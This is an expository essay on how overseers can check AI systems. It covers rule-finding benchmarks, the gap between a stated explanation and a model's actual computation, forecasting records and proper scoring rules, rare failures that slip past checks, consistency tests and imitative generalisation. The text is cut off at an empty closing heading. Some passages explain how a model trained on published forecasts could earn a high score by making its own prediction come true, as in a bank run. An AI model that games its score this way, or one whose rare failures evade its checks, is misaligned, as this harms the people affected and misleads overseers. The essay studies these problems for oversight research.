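*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can find hidden rules in text adventures where a guardian's class and role determine which weapon defeats it. Suppose a player knows only that a ranger who is a prophet needs a large red weapon and that a captain who is a chirurgeon needs a short purple one. The class could determine the size and the role the colour, or the role could determine both. These rules differ for a ranger who is a chirurgeon, since the first gives a large purple weapon and the second a short purple one. To separate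 such rules, the benchmark's demonstrations include cases that vary one attribute while holding the other fixed.

The researchers also varied how many demonstrations two of the models received. On four of the eight tasks, performance improved until there were enough demonstrations to identify the rule, and doubling that number made no further difference. This suggests that the models benefited from demonstrations that ruled out rival rules, not just from having more demonstrations.

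Outside a game, nobody can list every rival rule. An overseer can still look for rivals that seem likely and test cases where the rules give different answers. The percentages above don't apply to cases picked this way, which are not a random sample. It makes sense to use random cases to estimate how often a rule fails, as well as picked cases to tell it apart from its rivals.

### Whether AI systems look for refuting cases

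We might hope that the AI system would test its stated rule on new cases itself. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason studied how people test rules. He told 29 participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. Someone who suspects "each number is two more than the last" may propose 8, 10, 12, and Wason would answer yes. But his rule was "any three increasing numbers", so 1, 2, 3 would have been a better test. Wason would also answer yes to that triple, which would show that the guess is wrong because 1, 2, 3 doesn't fit it.

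Only six participants got the rule right on their first announcement, though 21 found it eventually. Those six had proposed 1.79 triples that contradicted their current guess for every one that agreed with it, compared with 0.24 for everyone else.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven language models on the same kind of game, counting three Qwen models twice, with and without extended reasoning. Each played 80 games of up to 45 turns. In every turn the model stated its current guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the hidden rule. All eleven favoured triples that agreed with their guesses, proposing between 0.14 and 0.72 contradicting triples for each agreeing one. Their success rates ranged from 6% to 73%, and models that proposed more contradicting triples tended to do better.

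That correlation doesn't prove that contradicting tests caused the success. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 33% of games without extended reasoning and 41% with it, although its ratio of contradicting to agreeing tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14. Changing the instructions gives better evidence. In one version, the researchers told the models to pick a property of the last triple and construct a new triple with the opposite property. In another, the models had to state one rule for the triples that fitted and another for those that didn't. Among the six models with extended reasoning, average success rose from 42% to about 55% with the first instruction and about 57% with the second. Among the five models without extended reasoning, the first instruction raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

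A test case that agrees with a guess can also refute it. If the guess is "any increasing numbers" and the hidden rule is "increasing even numbers", then 1, 2, 3 agrees with the guess but breaks the rule, which shows that the guess is wrong. Joshua Klayman and Young-Won Ha made this criticism of Wason's interpretation in 1987. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge it, but kept Wason's measure because most of their hidden rules were broad. In real research nobody knows beforehand whether a guess is too narrow or too broad, so an overseer would want both cases that agree with the guess and cases that don't. A long list of successes on cases the system chose is weak evidence for its rule.

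### Predicting the data and describing the model

A model's stated rule can predict its decisions perfectly without describing how it makes them. Suppose a model classifies whole numbers by whether they are divisible by 9. Its stated rule is to add up the digits and check whether the sum is divisible by 9, but it actually uses long division. Both methods give the same answer for every number, so no new case can show that the explanation is false.

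Someone who only wants to sort numbers can ignore this, because the digit rule is true and they can apply it themselves. But finding out what the model will do after further training, or whether it has another motive for its answers, requires evidence about the model's own calculations.

The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits is a real example of this gap. Someone who said it used Newton's laws would have passed a test on its orbit predictions but been wrong about how the network made them.

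A model can sometimes state a rule it has learned from examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and five places with names like "City 50337". The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres from the place being described, and no training document identified that place. Afterwards the model named the right city 56% of the time on average, without writing out any reasoning.

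In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions, such as $x+14$ or $x$ divided by 3 and rounded down. It could then correctly define most of them in writing, but struggled with more complex ones. The researchers never trained it to give definitions, so it hadn't learned to produce ones that a rater would like.

They also found that predicting well and stating the rule are partly separate abilities. When each training document used one of two functions without naming it, GPT-3.5 learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but was poor at identifying the two functions. GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at answering questions about the hidden structure, even on three tasks where its predictions were no better.

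The researchers called the ability unreliable and thought that models of the time, which are now old, were unlikely to show it in situations that mattered for safety. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites later work in which language models could describe the behaviour that researchers were training them to display.

A model may also state a fluent rule that draws little on the data people gave it. Liu, Yu and He asked GPT-4o for rules to identify truthful hotel reviews, signs of pneumonia in X-rays and three other kinds of item. Its best rule for each task was right 68.6% of the time on average, whether it was given 30 labelled examples or none. Apparently the rules came mostly from what the model had already learned in training. Testing a rule on held-out cases works the same way wherever the rule comes from, but someone hoping to learn something new from the data could easily mistake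 the model's earlier learning for a discovery.

Zheng and colleagues measured whether stating a rule goes with acting on it. Six models did eight kinds of task, each with a hidden rule, and were scored on stating the rule and on succeeding in few attempts. Seven people tried a smaller set of the same tasks. The two scores tended to rise together, with a rank correlation of 0.54 for the models and 0.85 for the people, where 1 would mean that the rankings matched exactly.

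For individual models, however, the two scores sometimes differed widely. On a task in which one role overrides the usual rule, Gemini-3.1-Flash scored 0.60 for efficient success and zero for stating the rule. On a task about the order of actions, GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.03 for efficient success and 0.42 for stating the rule. People averaged 0.57 on both scores on that second task.

Some of the success without a stated rule looks like copying. On a task with two sets of rules for different classes, the models' success tracked the chance of guessing the right weapon by picking one from the demonstrations, not the amount of information about the rule. The researchers caution that their efficiency score can't fully exclude trial and error, and that seven people make a small comparison group. The six systems included small models such as GPT-5.4-mini, so the results may not hold for the strongest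 ones. Still, an overseer who wants to rely on a stated rule should test it by having somebody else apply it, because the model's own success could come from something it never stated.

### Chess concepts that resist statement

Some useful regularities may be hard to turn into a testable rule. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas in its play that human experts might not have and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

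The researchers represented each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. To find one, they compared AlphaZero's preferred line of play with lines it had considered and rejected, and searched for a direction along which the preferred line scored higher at every step. They kept a concept only if examples of it helped another AI program play similar positions better, and if it contained information missing from human games.

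In one of the resulting positions, most players would continue an attack by capturing with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which gives the opponent time but is the only way to keep the advantage. The 2025 version of the paper roughly describes the concept as "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board" and says that such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying them. The grandmasters therefore learned from example positions rather than from a stated rule.

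Each grandmaster first solved a set of puzzles, then studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and finally solved new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, from 33% to 58%, from 25% to 42% and from 38% to 44%. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with a very strong player, not whether a move was objectively best.

Each of the four players saw only 36 to 48 puzzles over the three phases. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per phase for three of the players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean the fourth player improved by a single puzzle. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 39 percentage points for a score on 12 puzzles, which is larger than two of the other three gains and about the same as the largest. It is encouraging that all four players improved, but Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

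Even if the grandmasters learned the concepts, they couldn't easily pass them on in a form that others could check. A club player could not tell from the rough description above which move to make, and two players might well choose different ones. Anyone who wants to test what the grandmasters learned has to give them more positions and see how well they play.

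## Judging a predictor by its record

Many AI systems make predictions without stating a rule that others could apply. A neural network might estimate a pump's chance of failing from thousands of small cues that nobody can put into words. Engineers can still judge the network by recording its predictions and comparing them with what happens.

### Scoring a probability

One outcome cannot show that a forecast of 70% was wrong, because the forecast allows for either result. Over many forecasts, people can check whether the forecaster is *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other percentage. Calibration alone is easy. If 2% of pumps fail, an engineer who gives every pump a 2% chance of failing is calibrated, but she can't tell anyone which pump to replace.

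The *Brier score* also reflects how well a forecaster tells cases apart. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome across all questions, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster really believes that a pump has a 70% chance of failing. If she reports 70%, she will score $0.3^2 = 0.09$ if the pump fails and $0.7^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't, so she expects to score $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. By the same calculation, she expects 0.25 if she reports 90% and 0.30 if she claims to be certain. In general, if she believes the probability is $p$ and reports $q$, her expected score is

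$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = p(1-p) + (q-p)^2.$$

Her report affects only the last term, which is smallest when $q = p$. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe, as they do here. Some natural rules aren't proper. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, the same forecaster would expect a penalty of $0.7 - 0.4q$, which she would minimize by claiming certainty ($q = 1$).

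A developer who trains a model with a proper rule on real outcomes therefore rewards it for accuracy, whether or not its forecasts sound plausible to a rater. But the incentive covers only questions that somebody eventually scores. Scores on different questions are also not comparable, because the term $p(1-p)$ varies with the question. The engineer who gives every pump a 2% chance of failing would score about 0.02, which looks excellent only because pumps rarely fail.

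### AI forecasters and the best human ones

The argument from track record is that if a system has predicted many outcomes well, people have good reason to rely on its next prediction, even if they can't follow its reasoning. The argument assumes that people learn the outcomes, that new cases resemble those already scored, and that the prediction doesn't change the outcome.

Some AI systems now have records close to those of the best human forecasters. The usual human standard is the *superforecaster*, someone with one of the best records in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI systems and people on dataset questions, which are about figures such as share prices, and market questions, which come from platforms where people bet on events or forecast them. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*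 reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters.

By July 2026 the gap between AI systems and superforecasters had nearly closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi AI's leading system uses several language models together and searches for recent information. A test for a difference between it and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so a gap of that size could easily be chance. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values of about 0.15. The lack of a statistically significant difference does not prove that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters.

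The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, and the Institute uses a statistical extrapolation to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Institute itself says the extrapolation becomes less reliable with time. The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

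A good score on market questions may also reflect copying, because ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) found that, after allowing for the number of entrants tested, none of the 527 demonstrably beat that price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Someone who wants a forecast on a question with no market would need to know how well these systems do without a price to copy.

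The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison because its professional forecasters and the AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. In four earlier rounds, from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 9 to 20 points. In summer 2026, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system.

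An AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants, for the first time in September 2026, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, considers such tournaments closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. But he concludes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that AI forecasters are now close to skilled human ones, which he had not believed a year earlier.

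### Outcomes that come late or never

Most of this evidence concerns events a few weeks or months ahead. ForecastBench adds a system to its main ranking 50 days after submission, and the questions in the Metaculus Cup were due to resolve by the end of the summer. Accuracy generally falls as the horizon lengthens. The Hindustan Times article cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell which events would happen as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. We can't tell from a record on two-month questions how an AI system would do on ten-year questions, and Christiano left open whether models transfer to long horizons.

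Developers can try to avoid the wait by asking a system to "forecast" past events using only information from before them. This works only if the model's training data doesn't reveal the outcomes. To test fifty-year forecasts this way, developers would need a model trained on nothing from the last fifty years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which draws on conversations with staff at the Forecasting Research Institute, treats long-term AI forecasting as unproven. The one encouraging study it mentions followed human forecasts over 25 years.

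A *conditional* forecast gives the probability of one event if another happens, such as a stock market crash if the Democrats win an election. If the Democrats lose, waiting won't show whether the forecast was good. About a year before the Astral Codex Ten article, the Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

A government choosing between policies usually needs a *causal* forecast, which is harder still. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election. "The economy will probably be bad if the Democrats win" could then be an accurate conditional forecast, even if their winning did the economy no harm. The Institute's researchers are studying the difference in Freeciv, a computer strategy game, because they can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe what follows, which nobody can do with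 an election. They can use the game to test whether AI systems confuse the two kinds of forecast, though the systems' performance there may not carry over to real policies.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has compared the problem with the way science discovers new truths. He thinks one of the main ways it does so is through outcome signals, such as whether an idea solves a practical problem or correctly predicts an experiment. Training a model on outcomes copies this. But Hubinger notes that many fields advance without new experiments, and philosophy can advance without any. Outcome signals also give people a reason to make discoveries but not to share them, as when a company profits from a result it keeps secret.

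He is more hopeful about markets, because investors will pay today for an idea they expect to work later. For AI, this would mean training one model to forecast and then rewarding other models for ideas that change its forecasts. An overseer could use this to judge a research proposal years before its results come in, but she would be relying on the forecasting model's long-range predictions, which have been checked against the fewest outcomes.

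### New cases and rare failures

A predictor with a long, good record on ordinary questions may still do poorly on a new subject. Astral Codex Ten says that leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. One explanation is that forecasters start from how often similar things happened in the past, which usually works well but fails for AI. Another is that advances in different AI capabilities tend to come together, so a forecaster who underestimates the overall pace will get dozens of questions wrong at once. On that view, the misses are weaker evidence against the method than their number suggests. Likewise, fifty correct forecasts that all depend on one election are not fifty independent successes.

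A predictor can also fail disastrously on cases just like the ones in its record, if it fails rarely enough. A commenter put this problem to Christiano in a discussion of one of his proposals. Suppose developers check a model on $N$ questions and then use it on $10N$ more from the same pool. On every question, the model gives a disastrous answer with probability $1/(10N)$. The chance that it passes all $N$ checks is

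$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90,$$

and the chance of at least one disaster in the next $10N$ answers is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10N}\right)^{10N} \approx 1-e^{-1} \approx 0.63.$$

Such a model has a 90% chance of a perfect record over 1,000 checks, and then a 63% chance of at least one disaster in its next 10,000 answers. This doesn't require the model to detect when people are checking it, because it behaves the same way throughout.

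More checks help, but developers would need a very large number of them. By the earlier rule of thumb, $N$ checks without an error put the error rate below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, and that limit is 30 times this model's actual rate. Developers would need about $30N$ checks without an error to lower the limit to $1/(10N)$, and a model with that error rate would still have a 63% chance of a disaster. Lowering that chance to 5% would take nearly $600N$ such checks, or about 60 for every answer the model will give in use.

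The average score gives little warning either. A forecast can add at most 1 to the total Brier score, so one completely wrong forecast in 10,000 raises the average by only 0.0001, however many people it harms.

Christiano agreed that random checks only limit the average error, and that developers would need something else for failures too rare to appear in training. He suggested some form of *adversarial training*, in which people or other AI systems search for inputs that make the model fail and then train it to handle them. This can find failures that depend on the input much faster than random sampling can. It won't help much against a model that fails purely at random, because no input is more likely than another to reveal the problem.

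### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecast about people can change what they do, whereas an astronomer's forecast of Mars's position doesn't affect the planet's motion. Suppose a bank has a 30% chance of failing this month if depositors see no forecast or are told that the chance of failure is below 50%. If the forecast is 50% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the chance of failure rises to 98%.

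A forecast of 30% is then accurate, and so is one of 98%. Researchers call such a prediction a *fixed point*, because it remains accurate after people have reacted to it. However, a forecaster who publishes 30% expects a Brier score of 0.21, while one who publishes 98% expects about 0.02. If developers train a model on published forecasts, the Brier score will therefore favour the 98% forecast, which causes the bank run. The model would also build up an excellent record, so an overseer who looked only at the record would have no reason to suspect a problem.

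One proposed remedy is to hide a small, random share of the model's predictions while gathering training data. Developers hide them before anyone reads them and score the model only on those. Nobody can react to a hidden prediction, so the model can't improve its score by influencing depositors. The model also can't identify the hidden predictions in advance, so it scores best by giving its real estimate every time, which is 30% in the bank example.

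People who read the other predictions learn what the model predicts would happen if nobody read them. That may be what they want from a flood warning, since they can then try to prevent the damage. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what will happen after the warning goes out.

The method also requires a lot of data. If the process erases 1% of predictions, developers need 30,000 predictions to get 300 scored ones. People also can't use the erased forecasts, which might have prevented a disaster. Hiding the prediction doesn't help if the model can affect the outcome in some other way. For example, a system that can also trade the bank's shares could still improve its score by making the bank's failure more certain.

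### Checking forecasts against each other

When nobody will know the outcome in time, people can still check whether a system's forecasts are consistent with each other. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked language models for the probability of an event, such as women holding more than half the seats in the US Senate in 2035, and for the probability that it would not happen. The two probabilities must sum to 100%. If a model gives 60% to both, people can tell before 2035 that at least one is wrong by 10 percentage points or more, but not which one.

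GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, missed the required sum by more than 0.2 on 10.9% of these pairs, and GPT-3.5 did so on 52.6%. GPT-4 did much worse on a check of conditional probabilities, with serious violations in 58.8% of cases. These models are now old, and De Neufville wrote in August 2026 that AI forecasters now understand that probabilities add up to 100% but still sometimes misapply probability.

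The same researchers found inconsistencies in Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any person. It rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a board has no pawns and castling is no longer possible, rotating or mirroring it does not change who should win. In 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, the program's ratings of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.25. So a system with a superb record of winning can make judgements that an amateur can recognise as wrong. A search for inconsistencies found up to nine times as many of the largest discrepancies as random sampling did.

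Consistency would be more useful if it also indicated accuracy. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether it does in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, using ten kinds of check. They measured inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For example, suppose a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning, and will pay $0.60 for a bet that returns $1 if that candidate wins. A trader can sell the forecaster both bets for $1.20 and pay out at most $1, whoever wins.

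The researchers then compared each forecaster's inconsistency with its Brier score on questions whose answers had become known. The most informative check tested whether the probability of P, multiplied by the probability of Q given P, equaled the probability of both. On questions from forecasting platforms, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score, so less consistent forecasters were generally less accurate. For the simple check on a claim and its negation, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions from news articles. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested a limited range of forecasters and that part of the correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

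The researchers adjusted the forecasts of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to satisfy particular consistency checks. The forecasts became more consistent on those checks, but did not reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy against real outcomes. Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they instructed GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Its serious violations on negated questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but those on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

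A forecaster that gives every question 50% passes the negation check, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%, but fails the check on P and Q, because 50% of 50% is 25%. Even a forecaster that passes every check can be badly wrong. One that predicts as if all emeralds are grue could give a 99% chance that the first emerald examined in 2031 will be blue and a 1% chance that it won't, with all its conditional probabilities consistent with those numbers. No trader could guarantee a profit against it before someone examines the emerald.

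## Choosing rules by human plausibility as well as fit

Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, yet almost everybody would bet that the next one will be green. That preference must come from what people believed before they examined the emeralds. A *prior* is how probable someone judges a hypothesis to be before considering the data. Neural networks have something like a prior too, because training reaches some ways of fitting the data, such as those with small weights, more easily than others. Christiano thinks this implicit prior is far from what a thoughtful person would believe, and that networks therefore extend what they learn to new cases in ways people wouldn't endorse.

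In 2020 he proposed a way to use the human prior instead and called it *learning the prior*. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, worked on the idea with him and explained a simplified version in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). *Imitative generalisation* means searching for a stated rule that people find plausible and that lets them predict the known data, then having people apply it to new cases.

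### From a forecaster to a few pages of background

Christiano starts with two easier cases. Suppose a planning office has a record of forecasting questions from the last few years, with their outcomes, and wants forecasts on new questions about the coming years. If there are only a few past questions and a few new ones, the office can hire someone to study the whole record and then forecast each new question, so it doesn't need machine learning.

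Now suppose the record is still short but there are a million new questions. The forecaster studies the record and answers a random sample of 5,000 new questions. The office trains a model to predict her answers and uses it for the rest. A reader asked Christiano whether this only moves the problem to the model, which still has a strange prior of its own. He replied that the model only handles questions from the same pool as its training sample. The forecaster has already generalized from the past to the future, and the model fills in the answers she had no time to give. It might still fail on rare questions, as any model might.

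In the hard case, the record might also have billions of entries, while the forecaster has time to read only a few pages. Christiano proposes searching for the most useful few pages, which he calls $Z$. They might contain methods for extrapolating trends, background assumptions and estimates of important quantities. The forecaster takes $Z$ as given and considers one question at a time.

A good $Z$ is believable and would have led her to good forecasts on the recorded questions. Bayes' rule combines these two requirements. The probability of $Z$ after seeing the record is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability of the recorded outcomes if $Z$ is true. Let $x$ be a recorded question and $y$ its outcome. If the outcomes are independent once $Z$ is given, their joint probability is a product with one factor for each question. Logarithms turn the products into sums,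 so the most probable $Z$ is the one that maximises

$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x, Z).$$

People supply both terms. For the prior, they read a candidate $Z$ and judge how plausible it is. For the sum, they read $Z$ and a question, and say how probable each answer is. Because the search needs far too many of these judgements for people to make them all, models learn to imitate them:

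1. People judge the plausibility of some candidates, and a *plausibility model* learns to predict their judgements. In practice they would compare pairs of candidates, which is easier than giving each one a probability.
2. People use various candidates to forecast some of the recorded questions, and a *forecast model* learns to predict what a person with a given $Z$ would say.
3. A program uses the two models to score candidates on the whole record and searches for the best one. As the search reaches new kinds of candidate, people judge some of those as well, and the developers retrain the models.
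4. People use the winning $Z$ to forecast a random sample of the new questions. Another model learns to predict these forecasts and answers the remaining new questions.

The developers could save effort by skipping the last step and applying the forecast model directly to the new questions. But they would then rely on a network to carry over what it learned from old cases to different ones, which they wanted to avoid.

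The forecast model learns to predict what a person with $Z$ would say, even where that person would be wrong. If the developers rewarded it for accuracy instead, it could store facts about the record in its own weights, where nobody could read them. When the target is human answers, those facts improve the score only if they are in $Z$.

### Huskies on snow

Barnes gives the example of sorting photos of dogs by breed. The labellers are familiar with dogs but can't identify every breed. They have one set of photos with the breeds marked and another set without. In the marked photos every husky is on snow, while in the unmarked ones some huskies are on grass. Suppose also that no other breed in the marked photos is on snow. Two rules then fit the marked photos equally well. The first is that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and the second is that a photo shows a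 husky if it has snow in it.

A network may well learn the snow rule and then fail to recognise huskies on grass. People who have never heard of huskies would still find the wolf rule more plausible, because they expect the name of a breed to depend on the dog, not the background. If the search picks the wolf rule, a labeller who reads it will probably identify a husky on grass correctly.

Suppose people give the wolf rule a prior of 0.01 and the snow rule a prior of 0.0001. If people using either rule would give the correct labels the same probabilities, the rules fit equally well, and the wolf rule wins because its prior is 100 times higher.

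Better fit can overturn this. In some of the marked photos, the husky might be so far from the camera that someone using the wolf rule gives "husky" a probability of only 0.5, while someone using the snow rule gives it 0.95. Each of these photos favours the snow rule by a factor of $0.95/0.5 = 1.9$. The ratio of the snow rule's probability to the wolf rule's after seven and after eight such photos is

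$$\frac{0.0001 \times 0.95^7}{0.01 \times 0.5^7} \approx 0.89, \qquad \frac{0.0001 \times 0.95^8}{0.01 \times 0.5^8} \approx 1.70.$$

So it takes eight photos to overturn the prior. Much smaller advantages also add up. If the snow rule gives 0.505 where the wolf rule gives 0.5, the snow rule takes the lead after 463 photos. With billions of known cases, human plausibility therefore decides only between candidates that fit almost equally well.

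A more detailed $Z$ could avoid this failure, provided the search finds it. It might include the facts that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf, and that all the huskies in the marked photos happen to be on snow. People could then give 0.95 to the distant dogs as well. Even if they gave this version a prior of only 0.001, it would overtake the plain wolf rule after four photos and stay ten times more probable than the snow rule. It would also give labellers no reason to expect snow in the other set.

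Choosing a single hypothesis can also discard useful uncertainty. If the plain wolf rule and the snow rule are the only candidates, then after seven of the distant photos the wolf rule has a probability of about 53% and the snow rule 47%. A careful forecaster would take both into account. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior* (2022), Christiano meant $Z$ to express a full range of beliefs in this way, but in every concrete description the scheme seems to choose only the most probable hypothesis.

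Barnes acknowledges that nobody needs imitative generalisation to identify dogs, since a breed guide would do. The method would be useful where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to work out from a few examples.

### Explanations that people have to use

A simpler scheme would train a model to explain each of its predictions, rewarding it for being right and penalising it for explanations that sound suspicious. A commenter asked Barnes whether her proposal differed from this in any important way. She replied that nothing in the simpler scheme makes the explanation match the model's actual reasoning, so the explanation may be a poor guide to what the model will predict in new cases. Imitative generalisation instead scores $Z$ by how well people predict when they use it.

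Bob refuses ice cream every third day, but a rater may prefer the explanation that he refuses on cold days. In imitative generalisation, people would have to use that explanation to predict his recorded choices. If the weather has nothing to do with the cycle, they can't do better than someone who knows only that Bob refuses a third of the time. That person would give his actual choices a probability of about 0.53 each, as a geometric average, while someone using the three-day rule might give them 0.95. Each day's choice then multiplies the odds in favour of the three-day rule by about 1.8 on average. Even if people found the cold-day rule 1,000 times more plausible to begin with, the three-day rule would typically overtake it within about 12 days. The rule also no longer has to describe a model's hidden calculations, because people apply it themselves.

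### Written text or a labelled network

$Z$ has to contain whatever a network could learn from the data, in a form that a program can search and people can use. Finding a $Z$ that does all of this is hard.

People can read ordinary text in small amounts, but a text containing everything a large network had learned could be enormous. Christiano considered a whole library, or a text of trillions of words that another model would produce piece by piece on request. People would need help finding the relevant parts, perhaps from two AI systems that debate what $Z$ implies about a question.

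Finding a good long text is also hard, because developers can't improve a text by tiny adjustments as they can a network's weights. Barnes suggests that people could propose hypotheses and a model could learn to propose similar ones, so that the search covers only hypotheses a person might suggest.

She thinks a bigger problem is that some knowledge may be very hard to put into words. People probably learn to recognise dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions, just as the grandmasters learned AlphaZero's ideas from positions. Diagrams could help with dogs because human vision is so good, but it is much less clear what would help someone understand how proteins fold.

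Barnes therefore considers using a neural network with written labels as $Z$. One label might be "neuron 327 indicates dog ears", and another "the last neuron indicates a husky". The search would adjust the weights and labels together, and people would judge how plausible the labelled network is and use it to make predictions. The network could do work that people can't describe. For example, a blind labeller would find it almost impossible to sort photos using written instructions about individual pixels, but could do it fairly easily if a network detected floppy ears, tails and fluffy coats for her.

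However, the labels might be wrong. If the search labels a snow detector as a husky detector, people who trust the label will do just as well on the marked photos. Barnes hopes the prior would prevent this. Someone who looked inside the network might see that "snow" alone triggered "husky", with no contribution from ears, coat or tail, and reject the "husky" label as implausible. But this only works if the "snow" label is correct. If that neuron were mislabelled "white fur", the connection would look sensible. To discover the mistake, people would have to test the neuron on pictures outside the marked set, such as a snowy field with no dog.

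Barnes compares this version to *microscope AI*, which she and others associate with Chris Olah. In microscope AI, people train a network, study what it has learned and use that knowledge themselves without deploying the network. One early tool was OpenAI Microscope, a collection of images showing what individual neurons in several vision networks respond to. Barnes says the team behind it learned a lot from it about identifying dog breeds. Imitative generalisation would search directly for something people can understand, whereas microscope AI starts with an ordinary network and tries to interpret it afterwards.

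The difference may not last. About a year after his original proposal, Christiano said he had mostly given up on a very large $Z$ produced by a separate model and now thought $Z$ would have to reflect the structure of the ordinary network. Geoffrey Irving, another alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that $Z$ would probably end up being the network's weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that if they are right, imitative generalisation may turn back into microscope AI. People would then still need to understand a trained network, the problem Flint's astronomers had at the start.

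### How good human priors are

People often misjudge how likely even a fairly simple claim is. A commenter on Barnes's post called this the main reason people need science. Barnes replied that science mostly collects more data and measures how well theories fit. Scientists still need a prior to choose among the infinitely many theories that fit any set of observations, and they prefer simple, elegant ones. She also argued that nobody can offer a better prior than a person's own best judgement with AI help. If people decided that a network's prior was better than theirs, they could adopt it.

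This shows that human judgement is a reasonable starting point, but not that it is accurate. How much an error matters depends on the known cases. Suppose people consider a false rule a million times more plausible than the true one. If some known cases each favour the true rule by a factor of 1.9, 22 of them are enough to correct the mistake. If no known case separates the rules, more data of the same kind won't help, and those are the situations in which the scheme depends on people's judgements of plausibility.

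A large $Z$ is also hard to judge as a whole. If $Z$ is a list of statements, its prior might be the probability that all of them are true. For 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% probable, that probability is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.00004. If the statements are all rewordings of one claim, the probability is 0.99. A single contradiction makes it zero. People would therefore need to know how the statements depend on each other, but they can keep only a few in mind at once.

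Judging a few statements at a time is not always enough. *Notes on Learning the Prior* shows this with a four-sided die, but two fair coins are a clearer example. Suppose the statements are "the first coin is heads", "the second coin is heads" and "the coins match". Each has a probability of 1/2, any two are both true with probability 1/4, and all three are true with probability 1/4. If the last statement is "the coins differ" instead, the single and paired probabilities stay the same, but the three statements can't all be true. Someone who only checked pairs couldn't tell the two lists apart. The same problem can occur with groups of any size.

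Irving gave a reason to doubt that the statements can be sorted into separate groups and each group judged independently. A language model can turn a sentence about huskies into one about ripe tomatoes through a long series of tiny changes. Each sentence is closely related to its neighbours, so there is no obvious place to separate the husky group from the tomato group.

Barnes suggested that people would only need to judge whether a particular change makes $Z$ more or less plausible, not judge the whole of $Z$. This is much easier when the change affects only one part. But someone who replaced "the coins match" with "the coins differ" would have to notice how the new statement interacts with the other two, which could be hundreds of pages apart in a long $Z$. Barnes wasn't sure how much of an obstacle this would be in practice.

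### Cost and misleading candidates

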